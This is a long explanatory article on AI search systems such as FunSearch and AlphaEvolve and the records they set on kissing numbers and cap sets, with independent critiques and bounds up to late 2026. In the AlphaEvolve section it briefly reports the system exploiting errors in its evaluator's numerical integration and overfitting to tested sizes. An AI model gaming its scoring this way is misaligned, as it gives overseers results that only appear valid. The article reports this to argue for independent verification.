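# Mathematical constructions found by AI search: what they show about machine capability and why they need independent checks

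## Constructions, bounds and the programs that score them

A construction is an explicit mathematical object with stated properties, such as a set of points no two of which lie too close together, or a graph that avoids a certain pattern. Mathematicians have always looked for constructions by hand, for decades also with special-purpose computer programs, and in recent years with AI systems. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, and PackingStar, from Peking University and partners in Shanghai, have found objects that beat the best on record in combinatorics (the mathematics of finite structures) and in geometry. How much such an object proves depends on the question behind it and on how carefully someone has checked it. The kissing number problem, which is more than three centuries old, shows why.

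### The kissing number

The kissing number of a dimension is the largest number of equal, non-overlapping spheres that can touch one central sphere of the same size. In the plane it is 6, so at most six pennies lying flat on a table can touch another penny. In ordinary space it is 12. Isaac Newton and the astronomer David Gregory disagreed about the number in 1694, as Pfender and Ziegler (2004) recount in *Kissing Numbers, Sphere Packings, and Some Unexpected Proofs*. Newton said 12, while Gregory thought a thirteenth ball could fit. Gregory's guess was reasonable, because twelve balls around a central one leave visible gaps. Schütte and van der Waerden proved Newton right in 1953.

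In higher dimensions nobody can look at the gaps, but a point is still just a list of coordinates, and the question turns into algebra. Takhanov (2026), in *Latin cubes of order 4 and 4320-point quaternionic constructions in R^16*, gives the short derivation. Let every sphere have radius 1 and put the centre of the middle one at the origin. Each touching sphere then has its centre at distance 2, and halving those centres gives unit vectors, that is, vectors of length 1. Two touching spheres do not overlap as long as their centres are at least 2 apart, so the unit vectors x and y must be at least 1 apart. Because |x − y|² = 2 − 2⟨x, y⟩, this means

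⟨x, y⟩ ≤ 1/2 for every two different vectors in the set.

The inner product ⟨x, y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For unit vectors it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so the condition means that any two directions differ by at least 60 degrees.

One construction in four dimensions uses every vector with two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the other two equal to 0. There are six ways to place the nonzero coordinates and four ways to choose their signs, which gives 24 vectors, all of length √2. The inner product of any two different vectors is at most 1, and scaling them to length 1 reduces this bound to 1/2. So 24 spheres fit around a central sphere of the same size, and a reader can check this by hand.

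### Lower and upper bounds

Those 24 vectors prove that the kissing number in dimension 4 is at least 24. One valid object is enough to prove a lower bound like this, whether it came from a theorem, a lucky guess or a machine.

The same 24 vectors do not show whether 25 is possible. Even with a proof that no extra sphere fits into this arrangement, a different one might hold more. An upper bound applies to every arrangement, so its proof must cover them all, including those nobody has thought of.

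Philippe Delsarte began to develop one such method of proof in the early 1970s, and Pfender and Ziegler sketch how it works. The method uses a polynomial f(t) that is zero or negative for every t from −1 to 1/2, the range of possible inner products of two different kissing points. For any N kissing points, f(⟨x, y⟩) is summed over all N² ordered pairs, including each point paired with itself. Pairs of different points add zero or less, and each point paired with itself adds f(1), so the total is at most N·f(1). If f also meets a certain positivity condition, the total is at least c₀N², where c₀ is the average of f over random pairs of directions. Together, these two bounds give N ≤ f(1)/c₀ for any arrangement of the points.

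In dimension 8, the polynomial (t − 1/2)t²(t + 1/2)²(t + 1) has f(1) = 9/4 and c₀ = 3/320, so the upper bound f(1)/c₀ is exactly 240. A 240-point construction exists, so the kissing number is 240. The same method also gives the exact answer in dimension 24. In dimension 4, however, the polynomial used for dimension 8 gives a bound of only 28.8, and no polynomial gives a bound below 25. Oleg Musin had to modify the method to prove that the kissing number in dimension 4 is 24, a result he announced in 2003.

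Mathematicians know the exact kissing number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. Everywhere else they have a record, the best lower bound at a given date, and an upper bound somewhere above it. Cohn and Li (2024), in *Improved Kissing Numbers in Seventeen Through Twenty-One Dimensions*, a paper they revised in September 2026, list both for dimensions 1 to 24. A selection shows how uneven the knowledge is:

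| Dimension | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 44 | 4 |
| 8 | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| 11 | 604 | 868 | 264 |
| 16 | 4,320 | 7,320 | 3,000 |
| 17 | 5,730 | 10,978 | 5,248 |
| 24 | 196,560 | 196,560 | 0 |

A new construction can only raise the lower bound. Headlines about AI progress on the kissing problem nearly always refer to such an increase.

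### Finding against checking

To check a proposed set of N vectors, a program compares every pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 inner products. Twelve vectors need 66. The 4,320 vectors of the record in dimension 16 need 9,329,040, which an ordinary laptop can compute in seconds. Even the 196,560 vectors in dimension 24 need only about 19 billion.

Finding the set is harder. Even after someone has narrowed the choice to 100 candidate positions and wants the largest subset with no two too close together, there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets to choose from, about 10³⁰, and each further candidate doubles that number. The number of candidates also grows with the dimension. With ten possible values per coordinate, there are 1,000 candidate positions in dimension 3 and 10¹⁶ in dimension 16.

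The constructions in *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (Kamenetsky, 2026) are based on a set of 7,193 lines in dimension 48, each a pair of opposite points. Checking that no two lines are too close takes about 26 million comparisons. At one early stage of the search, Kamenetsky drew a pool of 141,140 candidate lines, and the number of subsets of that pool has more than 42,000 digits.

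Instead of trying every possibility, mathematicians have mostly relied on symmetry, which narrows the search to a few possibilities that a person can describe. But as Gabriele Nebe of RWTH Aachen University put it in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover New Way for Spheres to ‘Kiss’*, "there may be structures without any symmetry at all", and there is no good way to find them. That is one reason to use a machine, which can make a great many wrong guesses because each takes little computation to check.

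Many mathematical claims are not this easy to check. The claim that 41 spheres cannot fit in dimension 5 provides no object for a program to test. Claims about infinitely many cases are also hard to check, because a program can test a pattern in dimensions 5, 6 and 7 and still leave dimension 8 open. Sometimes there is an object, but testing its defining property takes a lot of computation. To confirm by brute force that a graph of 100 vertices has no ten that are all joined to each other, a program must rule out about 17 trillion groups of ten.

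A program can check a formula for a constant only to a limited number of digits. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers are hard to find and easy to check. For some, the answer is an object that beats a published bound or that nobody has yet found, and a program can test every required property. For others, the answer is an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal. The benchmark accepts a formula that agrees with the reference value to 20 digits, or to as many digits as are certain if there are fewer. A match is strong evidence, but two different formulas can agree to 20 digits and differ at the 21st, and Wang and colleagues treat a matching formula as a conjecture until someone proves it.

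### Programs that search

The evaluator is the program that scores candidates during a search. For the kissing problem, it can be a few lines of code that compute the inner product of every pair of vectors, return 0 if any exceeds 1/2, and otherwise return the number of vectors. Designers often give partial credit, for instance for having little overlap, because if every near miss scores 0, the scores can't guide the search towards a valid construction. The evaluator is the search's only link to the mathematical question, so if it contains a mistake, the search will drift towards candidates that score well because of that mistake. The finished object therefore needs a separate check, even if it scored highly during the run.

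The systems produce candidates using three techniques, often in combination. A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can write and edit computer code. In reinforcement learning, a program takes a series of actions, receives a score at the end, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes PackingStar, a system in which the score is the number of spheres in the finished arrangement. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, copies the better-scoring ones with changes, drops the worse ones, and repeats this for many rounds.

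Systems also differ in what counts as a candidate. PackingStar searches for the object itself by filling in the table of inner products between the spheres. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for a computer program that produces the object. FunSearch became known for its work on cap sets, which are sets of points in a certain finite geometry with no three on a line. In both systems, a language model rewrites existing programs, and the evaluator runs each new program and scores the object it produces. The program may print the object directly or search for it.

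The four-dimensional construction above can be written as a list of 24 vectors or as a program with one rule, "two entries equal to 1 or −1, the rest 0". A short program like this is easier to read than a table of coordinates, and it can be tried on cases its author never had in mind, though it may not do well on them. This one runs in any dimension n and gives 2n(n − 1) vectors. In dimensions 3 and 4 it gives 12 and 24, the exact answers, and in dimension 5 it gives 40, which equals the record. In dimension 6 it gives 60 against a record of 72, and in dimension 8 it gives 112, where the answer is 240.

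### Four questions to ask of a machine-found object

News reports tend to conflate four questions about a construction: whether it is valid, whether it is new, whether it is the best possible, and whether it generalises. Answering yes to one does not settle any of the others.

The first thing to check is that a construction is valid, since an invalid one proves nothing. Constructions found by people need this check as much as those found by machines. Quanta Magazine reports that when Anqi Li, then an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found room for extra spheres in dimension 17, she assumed she had made an arithmetic mistake, and she and her professor, Henry Cohn, checked the points on a computer. Cohn and Li have since published the coordinates and code to verify them. Computer checks can also go wrong because of rounding. When two spheres touch, the unit vectors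 pointing to their centers have an inner product of exactly 1/2, but ordinary computer arithmetic rounds, so a program can mistake a tiny overlap for a touch. Kamenetsky avoids this by using only whole numbers.

No evaluator can determine whether a construction is new, because that depends on the existing literature. For kissing numbers, the standard reference is Cohn's *Table of kissing number bounds* (2024), which lists the best known bounds for dimensions 1 to 48. Records are harder to establish in higher dimensions. Kamenetsky notes that published tables traditionally stop at 48 and resume at 64, and that two independent efforts have recently produced bounds for dimensions 49 to 55. A construction can also be new without setting a record. In dimension 5, mathematicians knew two different arrangements of 40 spheres for decades until Ferenc Szöllősi found a third. He then learned that another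 pair of researchers had already come across it without seeing its significance. In dimension 16, Takhanov counts 4,072,728,621 arrangements that match the record of 4,320 spheres, none of which can be rotated or reflected into another. One more such arrangement would be new in a sense, but it would not improve the bound.

A construction alone cannot show that an object is the best possible, and an object's rigidity or a record's age is weaker evidence than a proof. Takhanov proves that every one of his arrangements is jammed, meaning that no continuous motion is possible except turning the whole thing. But he does not claim that 4,320 is the maximum in dimension 16, where the proved upper bound is still 7,320. The records in dimensions 5, 6 and 7 go back to the nineteenth century, and Takhanov thinks their survival makes it a compelling conjecture that they are optimal. They may be, but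 a record's age is evidence only to the extent that people kept looking in different ways. The records in dimensions 17 to 21 had stood since 1967 when Cohn and Li beat all five with an idea that, as far as Li knew, nobody had bothered to try. Looking back on the long stagnation, Cohn told Quanta Magazine that "it wasn't because we were converging on the truth".

Machine-made records are too recent to have even that support. An OpenAI model recently found a way to place points in the plane so that unusually many pairs lie the same distance apart. The model did not prove its arrangement optimal, and the mathematician Will Sawin had already improved on it when Scientific American published *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Proofs of optimality may also hold only under extra restrictions. Ma and colleagues prove that several of PackingStar's arrangements, for variants of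 the kissing problem, are the largest possible if the inner products may take only a few fixed values. Whether they are also the largest without that restriction is an open question.

Finally, a construction generalises if it also works in other dimensions or for a related problem. A bare list of coordinates rarely does, but an idea may, within limits. Many vectors in the classical arrangements have an even number of minus signs, and Li's idea was to make that number odd, which opens up space for more spheres. This adds 1,024 spheres in dimension 19 and 2,048 in each of dimensions 20 and 21, and a more elaborate version works in dimensions 17 and 18. In dimension 22, the arrangement that Cohn and Li would start from has 43,164 points, while the record is 49,896. The odd signs do not open up enough space to make up the difference.

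## FunSearch and the cap set problem

In December 2023, *Nature* published *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues. The paper introduced FunSearch. The Google DeepMind team behind the system worked mainly on the cap set problem, where FunSearch beat two records. This is a single case, chosen by the people who built the system. But they also published a long supplement on how often the search failed, and mathematicians have since had three years to look for flaws in the result.

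### Caps by hand

The points in this problem have n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and arithmetic is modulo 3, so 1 + 2 = 0. Three different points lie on a line exactly when they add up to zero in every coordinate. That happens when the three entries in each coordinate are either all equal or all different. A cap set, or cap for short, is a set of points with no three on a line.

In the nine-point plane, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap. Three entries that are each 0 or 1 sum to zero modulo 3 only if they are all equal, so no three different points of this set sum to zero. The same argument gives a cap of 2ⁿ points in any dimension n.

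A cap in the plane cannot have five points. The plane splits into three rows, and each row is a line, so a cap has at most two points per row and five points would have to split 2, 2 and 1. Let P be the point that is alone in its row. Four lines pass through P, and each of the other eight points lies on exactly one of them. P's row contains no other cap point, so the other four cap points lie on the three remaining lines through P. At least two of them must be on the same line, which then contains three cap points including P, and a cap does not allow this. The largest cap in the plane therefore has 4 of the 9 points.

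*Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (Holden, 2026) lists the maximum cap set sizes in dimensions 3 to 6 as 9, 20, 45 and 112. The maximum is unknown from dimension 7 on. Checking every possible set is infeasible because dimension 8 alone has 6,561 points and, by the FunSearch team's estimate, about 3¹⁶⁰⁰ sets to consider.

Mathematicians care even more about how fast the maximum grows. If cₙ is the size of the largest cap in dimension n, the n-th root of cₙ approaches a constant C as n increases. The caps made of zeros and ones show that C is at least 2. Jordan Ellenberg, who later joined the FunSearch team, and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that C is at most 2.756. According to the editorial introduction to Fred Tyrrell's *New lower bounds for cap sets* (2023), the lower bound reached 2.2101 in 1994 and 2.2173 in 2004, then did not improve for nearly 20 years until Tyrrell raised it to 2.2180.

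### How the search works

People write most of the program. For caps, the fixed part, or skeleton, is a greedy algorithm. It scores all 3ⁿ points with a priority function, then repeatedly adds the highest-scoring point that does not complete a line with two points already chosen. The output is a cap whatever the priority function does, but its size varies, so the evaluator counts the points.

The search starts from a priority function that gives every point a score of 0, and ties are broken in dictionary order. In the plane, the skeleton then takes (0,0) and (0,1) and rules out (0,2) because it would complete a line. It takes (1,0), which rules out (2,0) and (2,2), and finally (1,1), which rules out (1,2) and (2,1). The result is the four-point cap described above. In every dimension this function produces the cap of all points whose coordinates are 0 or 1, so it gives 8 points in dimension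 3 and 256 in dimension 8.

A better function gives more. In dimension 3, there are nine points of the form (a, b, a² + b²), and Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, gives a short proof that no three of them lie on a line. A priority function that scores these points 1 and all others 0 makes the same skeleton return all nine, the maximum. FunSearch looks for functions like this in dimensions where nobody knows a good rule. It goes round the following loop:

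1. FunSearch keeps ten separate populations of priority functions, which the team calls islands. All of them start from the same trivial function.
2. To build a prompt, it picks an island at random and draws two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code. It pastes them in order of score, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds the empty heading of a version 2.
3. Codey, a Google language model for writing code, fills in the missing function. It does this four times per prompt. The team did not train it further on the problem.
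4. The evaluator puts each new function into the skeleton and runs it. It discards functions that crash, return something invalid, run for more than 30 seconds or need more than 2 gigabytes of memory.
5. The surviving functions join the island that their prompt came from. Every four hours FunSearch wipes the five islands with the weakest best scores, and restarts each with the best function of a randomly chosen survivor.

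The islands are there to preserve variety. With a single population, one early success can crowd out everything else, and the search gets stuck on small variations of it.

### Results

The largest known cap in dimension 8 had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. In dimension 9 it found one with 1,082, which equaled the record at the time.

The 512-point cap did not improve the lower bound on the growth constant C. Joining the coordinates of two caps gives a larger cap, so repeatedly combining any cap with itself gives a lower bound on C. The 512-point cap gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, but a 112-point cap in dimension 6 that Raymond Hill described in 1973 already gives 2.195. The better bounds use admissible sets, which specify how to combine small caps more efficiently.

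An admissible set is a collection of words of length n in the letters 0, 1 and 2, where every word has the same number w of nonzero letters and no two words have their zeros in the same places. For any three different words, there must also be a position where their letters are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in some order. To build a large cap, one takes three small caps A₀, A₁ and A₂ and replaces each letter of a word with a point from the matching cap. The small caps must satisfy the condition that three points matching any of those letter patterns never sum to zero. Three points from three different words then cannot lie on a line, because their parts at the position with one of these patterns do not sum to zero. If two points come from one word and the third from another, the rule about zeros guarantees such a position too.

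Admissible sets with more words give better bounds. A full-size admissible set, written I(n,w), uses every possible placement of the zeros. Tyrrell's bound of 2.2180 came from I(11,7), which has 330 words. FunSearch found I(12,7), which has 792 words and raised the bound to 2.2184. After the team noticed a symmetry in that set, a narrower search found I(15,10), which has 3,003 words, and then an incomplete set of 237,984 words of length 24, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

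*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that a computer search could improve a bound about infinitely many dimensions because it only had to produce one finite set and check it. The gain from 2.2180 to 2.2202 compounds with each dimension, so over 1,000 dimensions it multiplies the size of the cap by about 2.7. It covers only 0.4% of the distance to the upper bound.

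FunSearch also searched for rules for online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and each must be placed before the next appears, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. On test problems with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the rule that FunSearch evolved used 0.03% more. On a standard library of smaller problems, the gains ranged from modest (5.81% down to 5.30%) to large (4.94% down to 2.47%). The new rules fill a bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise leave a gap big enough for a later item. These figures are measurements on particular sets of items and, unlike a cap, prove nothing about untested cases.

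### Reading the winning programs

FunSearch returned a priority function as well as the 512 rows of numbers that a search over caps would have returned. People learned more from the function than from the numbers, and the supplement to the *Nature* paper describes how they learned from it.

Because the skeleton adds points in order of priority, the list came out grouped by number of nonzero coordinates. The first 128 points have no zeros, the next 256 have four nonzero coordinates, and the last 128 have five. Only half of all points without zeros are in the cap, so the team looked in the code for the rule that selects them. The function compares mirror-image coordinates, the second with the eighth, the third with the seventh, and the fourth with the sixth. It selects exactly the points where at least two of these three pairs match. With similar rules for the rest, the team could write down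 the whole cap without a search. They also noticed its similarity to Hill's cap.

The program for I(12,7) was even more useful. It divides a word's twelve positions into four groups of three, and rotating the letters within a group does not change the word's priority. The team checked the set and found the same symmetry. To see the pattern more clearly, they had rerun FunSearch with a slightly different score that penalised functions for giving high priority to words the skeleton then had to reject.

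Fewer than 1% of the full-size sets of this kind are symmetric, but the three runs that found a full-size set all found a symmetric one. So the team wrote a new skeleton that builds only symmetric sets. Each group of three letters then needs seven codes instead of 27. For words of 24 letters, this cut the number of possible words from 282 billion to under six million, which made the search feasible.

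The main argument for searching over programs is that a person can read the program, see what the object it builds has in common with older ones, and use that to restrict the next search. Some programs are harder to learn from. The function behind the 237,984 words is a dozen lines of odd constants and exponents, and the symmetry in its output comes from the skeleton that people wrote.

### Success rates and comparisons

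The supplement also records the failures. Of 140 runs in dimension 8, four found the 512-point cap. Admissible sets were easier, and all 15 runs beat the old bound on C, although only three of five runs found the full I(12,7) and two of five found the full I(15,10). One such experiment took about two million programs. The team estimated that repeating it with an open model would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400.

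To see which parts of the system matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and searched for I(15,10) again, running each version five times.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch with Codey | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier function per prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, only the first prompt | 0 of 5 |
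| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few to reliably tell 2 from 1, or even from 0. The average size of the sets is a better guide, and it fell most without the skeleton or without evolution. StarCoder's sets were still large enough to beat the old bound on C, so using a model at all mattered more than which of these two it was. Random edits never came within 240 words of the full set, even after more than 50 million programs. They also took a lot of manual work, because the team had to keep adding operations that good programs needed. Even so, they did better than the team had expected.

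The conventional alternative is a SAT solver, a general program that tries to satisfy a list of logical conditions. The team ran 1,024 copies of a leading solver for at least 50 hours each. Without help, the solver found I(9,5) but not I(10,6), while FunSearch reached I(12,7). With extra restrictions that Tyrrell had worked out by hand, the solver reached I(11,7). FunSearch reached I(15,10) using the symmetry, which the team did not give the solver. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of FunSearch's advantage came from searching over programs and how much came from the much smaller search space.

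### The bounds in late 2026

The record of 512 points in dimension 8 still stands. *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets* (2026) gives the proved upper bound as 771, so much larger cap sets may exist.

In November 2026 Holden explained where the 512 points come from. His method takes a cap that does not change when two of its coordinates switch sign. It replaces those two coordinates with four new ones, making eight copies of every point that had zeros in both original coordinates and four copies of every other point. Hill's cap has 16 points of the first type and 96 of the second, which gives 8 × 16 + 4 × 96 = 512. Holden proves that the result is always a cap and shows that in this case it is the FunSearch cap up to a change of coordinates.

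Holden then applied the method to a 236-point cap from 1994 and got 1,104 points in dimension 9, beating the 1,082 that FunSearch had matched but not improved. A different substitution in Hill's cap gave him 5,744 points in dimension 11, up from 5,504. He used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for exploratory computation, code and help with the manuscript, but his proofs can be followed without a computer.

The lower bound on C has risen further. In *X-evolve* (2025), Zhai and colleagues matched FunSearch's admissible sets with another language-model search, then found a set of 1,270,863 longer words. Eric Naslund announced a better bound in September 2026, and Lu proved a much better one two months later. The bounds in the table are rounded down.

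| Date | Lower bound on C | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2.2173 | Yves Edel, by combining caps |
| 2023 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell, with a SAT solver |
| December 2023 | 2.2202 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues, with FunSearch |
| August 2025 | 2.2203 | *X-evolve* |
| September 2026 | 2.2217 | Naslund |
| November 2026 | 2.2292 | Lu |

Together, the last two steps improved the bound by about four times as much as FunSearch had. Lu introduced a new kind of construction. Earlier constructions needed building blocks that were themselves caps, while Lu's seven-dimensional blocks may contain lines, because the way they fit together keeps lines out of the final set. To build one of the blocks, Lu deletes a coordinate from the 512 points of the FunSearch cap and starts from the 160 places where two of the resulting points coincide. A finite enumeration and exact integer comparisons certify the bound.

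Two other results prove limits that no search could have established. Tyrrell had conjectured that full-size admissible sets exist for every length and weight. *Admissible sets do not exist for all parameters* (Pebody, 2024) disproved this and showed that, apart from a few simple families, there are only finitely many. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) proved that multiplying any one cap with itself never gives the best possible growth. The proof includes a method for improving on any cap, but it would change the 2.2203 record only in the 452nd decimal place.

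### Ernest Davis's objections

Three weeks after the *Nature* paper appeared, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). He gave several reasons for thinking the excitement was unwarranted.

Davis's main point is that the language model has little to do with the mathematics. It receives two functions and writes a third, millions of times, without being told what they are for. Davis argues that even a model with superhuman mathematical ability would have no opportunity to use it in this role. He is nearly right. The published template for caps opens with the comment "Finds large cap sets", and by the team's description a prompt leaves out only the other functions, so the model, Codey, probably received that comment. It did not receive the greedy algorithm or the evaluator. The team doesn't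 claim much more for the model, describing it as a source of varied programs "with occasionally interesting ideas".

Davis concludes that the success indicates nothing about the model's knowledge of mathematics or its ability to reason. His point about reasoning is hard to dispute, but the model did contribute something, and the best evidence is in figures Davis obtained from the team. In the best run for I(15,10), the first function fell 1,161 words short of the full set. The shortfall was 468 after 840 calls to the model, 75 after 88,548 calls, and zero after 1,732,100. Random edits needed more than a million programs to get within 800 words of the full set. Codey needed far fewer attempts because it had learned from human code which changes to a function are likely to make sense.

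Davis also considers the range of suitable problems very small. Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator, a score that registers small improvements, and a skeleton with one part to improve. Davis suspects that it works only under these conditions, and adds that one can rarely know in advance whether a greedy algorithm with some priority function will solve a problem. Only trials on many more problems can settle this, and AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, has since had such trials.

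Davis also asks how many other problems the team tried before settling on the four in the paper, and notes that the paper does not report this. His objection stands, although the supplement does include some ties. On one problem from information theory, for example, FunSearch only equalled the best known value of 367. Ties on published problems don't show whether the team dropped others.

Davis's favorite part of the project was the discovery of the symmetry, and he gives Ellenberg "99.99%" of the credit for it. Ellenberg and his colleagues certainly did the thinking, but they had a rare symmetric set to study because the search kept producing such sets, and they could see the symmetry because the output was readable code. Davis agrees that the readable code mattered, and says the discovery could not have happened with an opaque neural network.

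The skeleton's simplicity surprised Davis. He thought that a more sophisticated search with a simpler priority function might well do better. The team had tried one step in that direction, using priority functions that depend on which points are already in the cap, and found no improvement. They report no trials of other search strategies, so Davis may be right.

Davis wondered why DeepMind, which is known for reinforcement learning, had not used it. Alhussein Fawzi, the paper's corresponding author, replied by email that the team had first tried it on the constructions themselves, where it did not scale to large problems, and had not tried it on functions. PackingStar has since used reinforcement learning on constructions to break records in geometry, so the team's difficulty with these problems does not show that the method fails in general.

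The FunSearch team and Davis also disagree about why the system works. The team attributes its success to a preference for short programs, since structured objects have short descriptions. They refer to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Davis points out that a program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap by trying everything, but would never finish in practice, so shortness cannot be the explanation. One reply is that the evaluator stops every program after 30 seconds, so the system prefers programs that are both short and fast. That is plausible, but no published comparison tests it, because no version of the system drops the preference for short code.

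Finally, Davis doubted that the results were especially important for mathematics, and called FunSearch one of the "most niche and least promising" ways to apply AI to the subject. News reports had emphasized that the mathematician Terence Tao once called the cap set problem "perhaps my favourite open question". Davis notes that Ellenberg and Gijswijt had already answered Tao's main question, about the upper bound, in 2017 by proving that C is less than 3. Later work is a better measure of the results' importance than Tao's remark. Mathematicians have built on them. Lu uses the 512-point cap, and *Equilateral-triangle-free sets in finite planes* (2026) uses the lower bound of 2.2202 in a theorem on a different problem. However, the largest gain in the lower bound on C since 2023 came from a new construction rather than a better program search.

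### What a single success can establish

The 512-point cap is enough to show that a search that relies on a language model can find a previously unknown mathematical object. It is larger than any cap in the earlier literature, so Codey cannot have copied it from its training data. Anyone can check it by computing the third point on the line through each of its 130,816 pairs of points and confirming that this point is not in the set.

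FunSearch succeeded in 4 of 140 runs in dimension 8, but there is no such figure for open problems in general. The team worked with a leading expert on a problem where checking is fast and the best known solutions are highly structured. On a problem without those advantages, all 140 runs might have failed.

We also can't tell from a broken record how hard it was to break. Hill's cap had been in the literature for 50 years, and Holden's derivation of the 512-point cap from it takes about a page. Many people may have tried and missed it, or hardly anyone may have looked. The result is also weak evidence about language models in late 2026. The team picked Codey for speed over quality, and the method didn't require the model to understand the problem. The success is mostly evidence about the search loop around the model, which combined a fast evaluator, a good program skeleton and two million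 attempts.

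## AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in May 2025. Six months later, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, reported the results of trying it on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner work at Google DeepMind, while Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, are outside mathematicians. The paper includes the failures, so it gives some idea of how often this kind of search works, which the FunSearch paper could not do with only four problems.

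### What changed from FunSearch

The basic loop is the same, but almost everything else grew, as a comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reprint from the original AlphaEvolve report shows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
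| Programs requested from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | Benefits from the strongest models |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Also background and feedback |
| Goals | One score | Several scores at once |

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system gets many ideas from Gemini Flash, a fast model, and fewer but better ones from the more powerful Gemini Pro.

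Ernest Davis, who had been sceptical of FunSearch, was more impressed by AlphaEvolve. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) called the drop from millions of programs to thousands "a remarkable and unexpected improvement" and wanted to know what caused it. He regarded most of the other changes as good but ordinary engineering. He also pointed out that AlphaEvolve has many settings, so it's hard to know how well it works without an experienced user.

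*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, lists a description of the problem in ordinary language and a starting program, typically a naive one, among the things the user has to supply. The user also has to supply the evaluator.

### Search mode

The team's first problem went badly. They asked AlphaEvolve for a mathematical function directly, so each call to the language model produced only one candidate. A call is also more expensive than scoring a function, and a conventional program can try millions of small changes in the time a model needs for a few suggestions. The team tried to compensate by having the evaluator also score thousands of simple variations on each suggestion. This restricted the search to variations the team had thought of, and the system exploited errors in the numerical integration.

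They later let AlphaEvolve write the search routine as well. In search mode, a round goes like this:

1. The language model sees some of the better search programs so far and writes a new one.
2. The evaluator gives the new program the best construction found so far and a fixed time limit, for instance 100 seconds.
3. The program tries to improve the construction, and may test millions of candidates without calling the language model again.
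4. Its score is the score of the best object it found, and later programs start from any improvement.

This may be part of the answer to Davis's question, since a thousand programs can now examine billions of objects.

Programs that explore widely tend to do well early in the search, and programs that make small adjustments do better near the end. The final construction often comes from a chain of programs, which makes the process hard to interpret. The user therefore loses the main advantage of FunSearch, a short program that shows how its output is built, but can still study and check the construction itself.

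### Generaliser mode

In generaliser mode, the program has to build a good object for any size n. The evaluator runs it on a range of sizes and averages the scores. The model can solve small cases by brute force, guess a pattern from the solutions and write it as code.

The team tried this on a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. An easy arrangement uses 2n − 2 tiles, which is 4,048 for the 2025 × 2025 grid in the competition. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, or 2,112 in this case.

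AlphaEvolve had to write a program for all n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that gave the optimal number of tiles for those sizes. One of these programs was optimal for only some other sizes, and some of the successful programs had no identifiable principle behind them. An average over test cases rewards success only on those cases, so success on other sizes may be luck unless it is later proved.

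Large test cases can mislead too. Another experiment sought a set of N numbers, modulo a prime p, with few different sums and few different products, where N is about √p. Known constructions give about N^(3/2). For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve got slightly below this. After analysing the construction, the team concluded that it had an advantage only because N was still fairly small, and that the advantage would become negligible as N grew.

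Showing the model less data often helped it generalise. When the team wanted readable programs that worked for many sizes, they showed the model earlier solutions only for small n.

### The count

In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that it had tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems, and that it had matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. Davis complained that the company had published the statements of only the 13 problems where AlphaEvolve had improved the result. He asked for the other statements, and for the human time, number of attempts and computing power behind each result.

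The November paper meets the first request on Davis's list. Georgiev and colleagues set out to report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly. They give much less information on the other items, and for most problems they state neither the number of runs nor the cost.

The paper has no overall scoreboard, but Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives one. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result in 23 of the 67 problems, equalled it in 36, and fell short in the remaining 8. That is 34%, 54% and 12%. Some of the results behind these numbers are:

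| Problem | Best earlier value | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest peak of an autocorrelation (smaller is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
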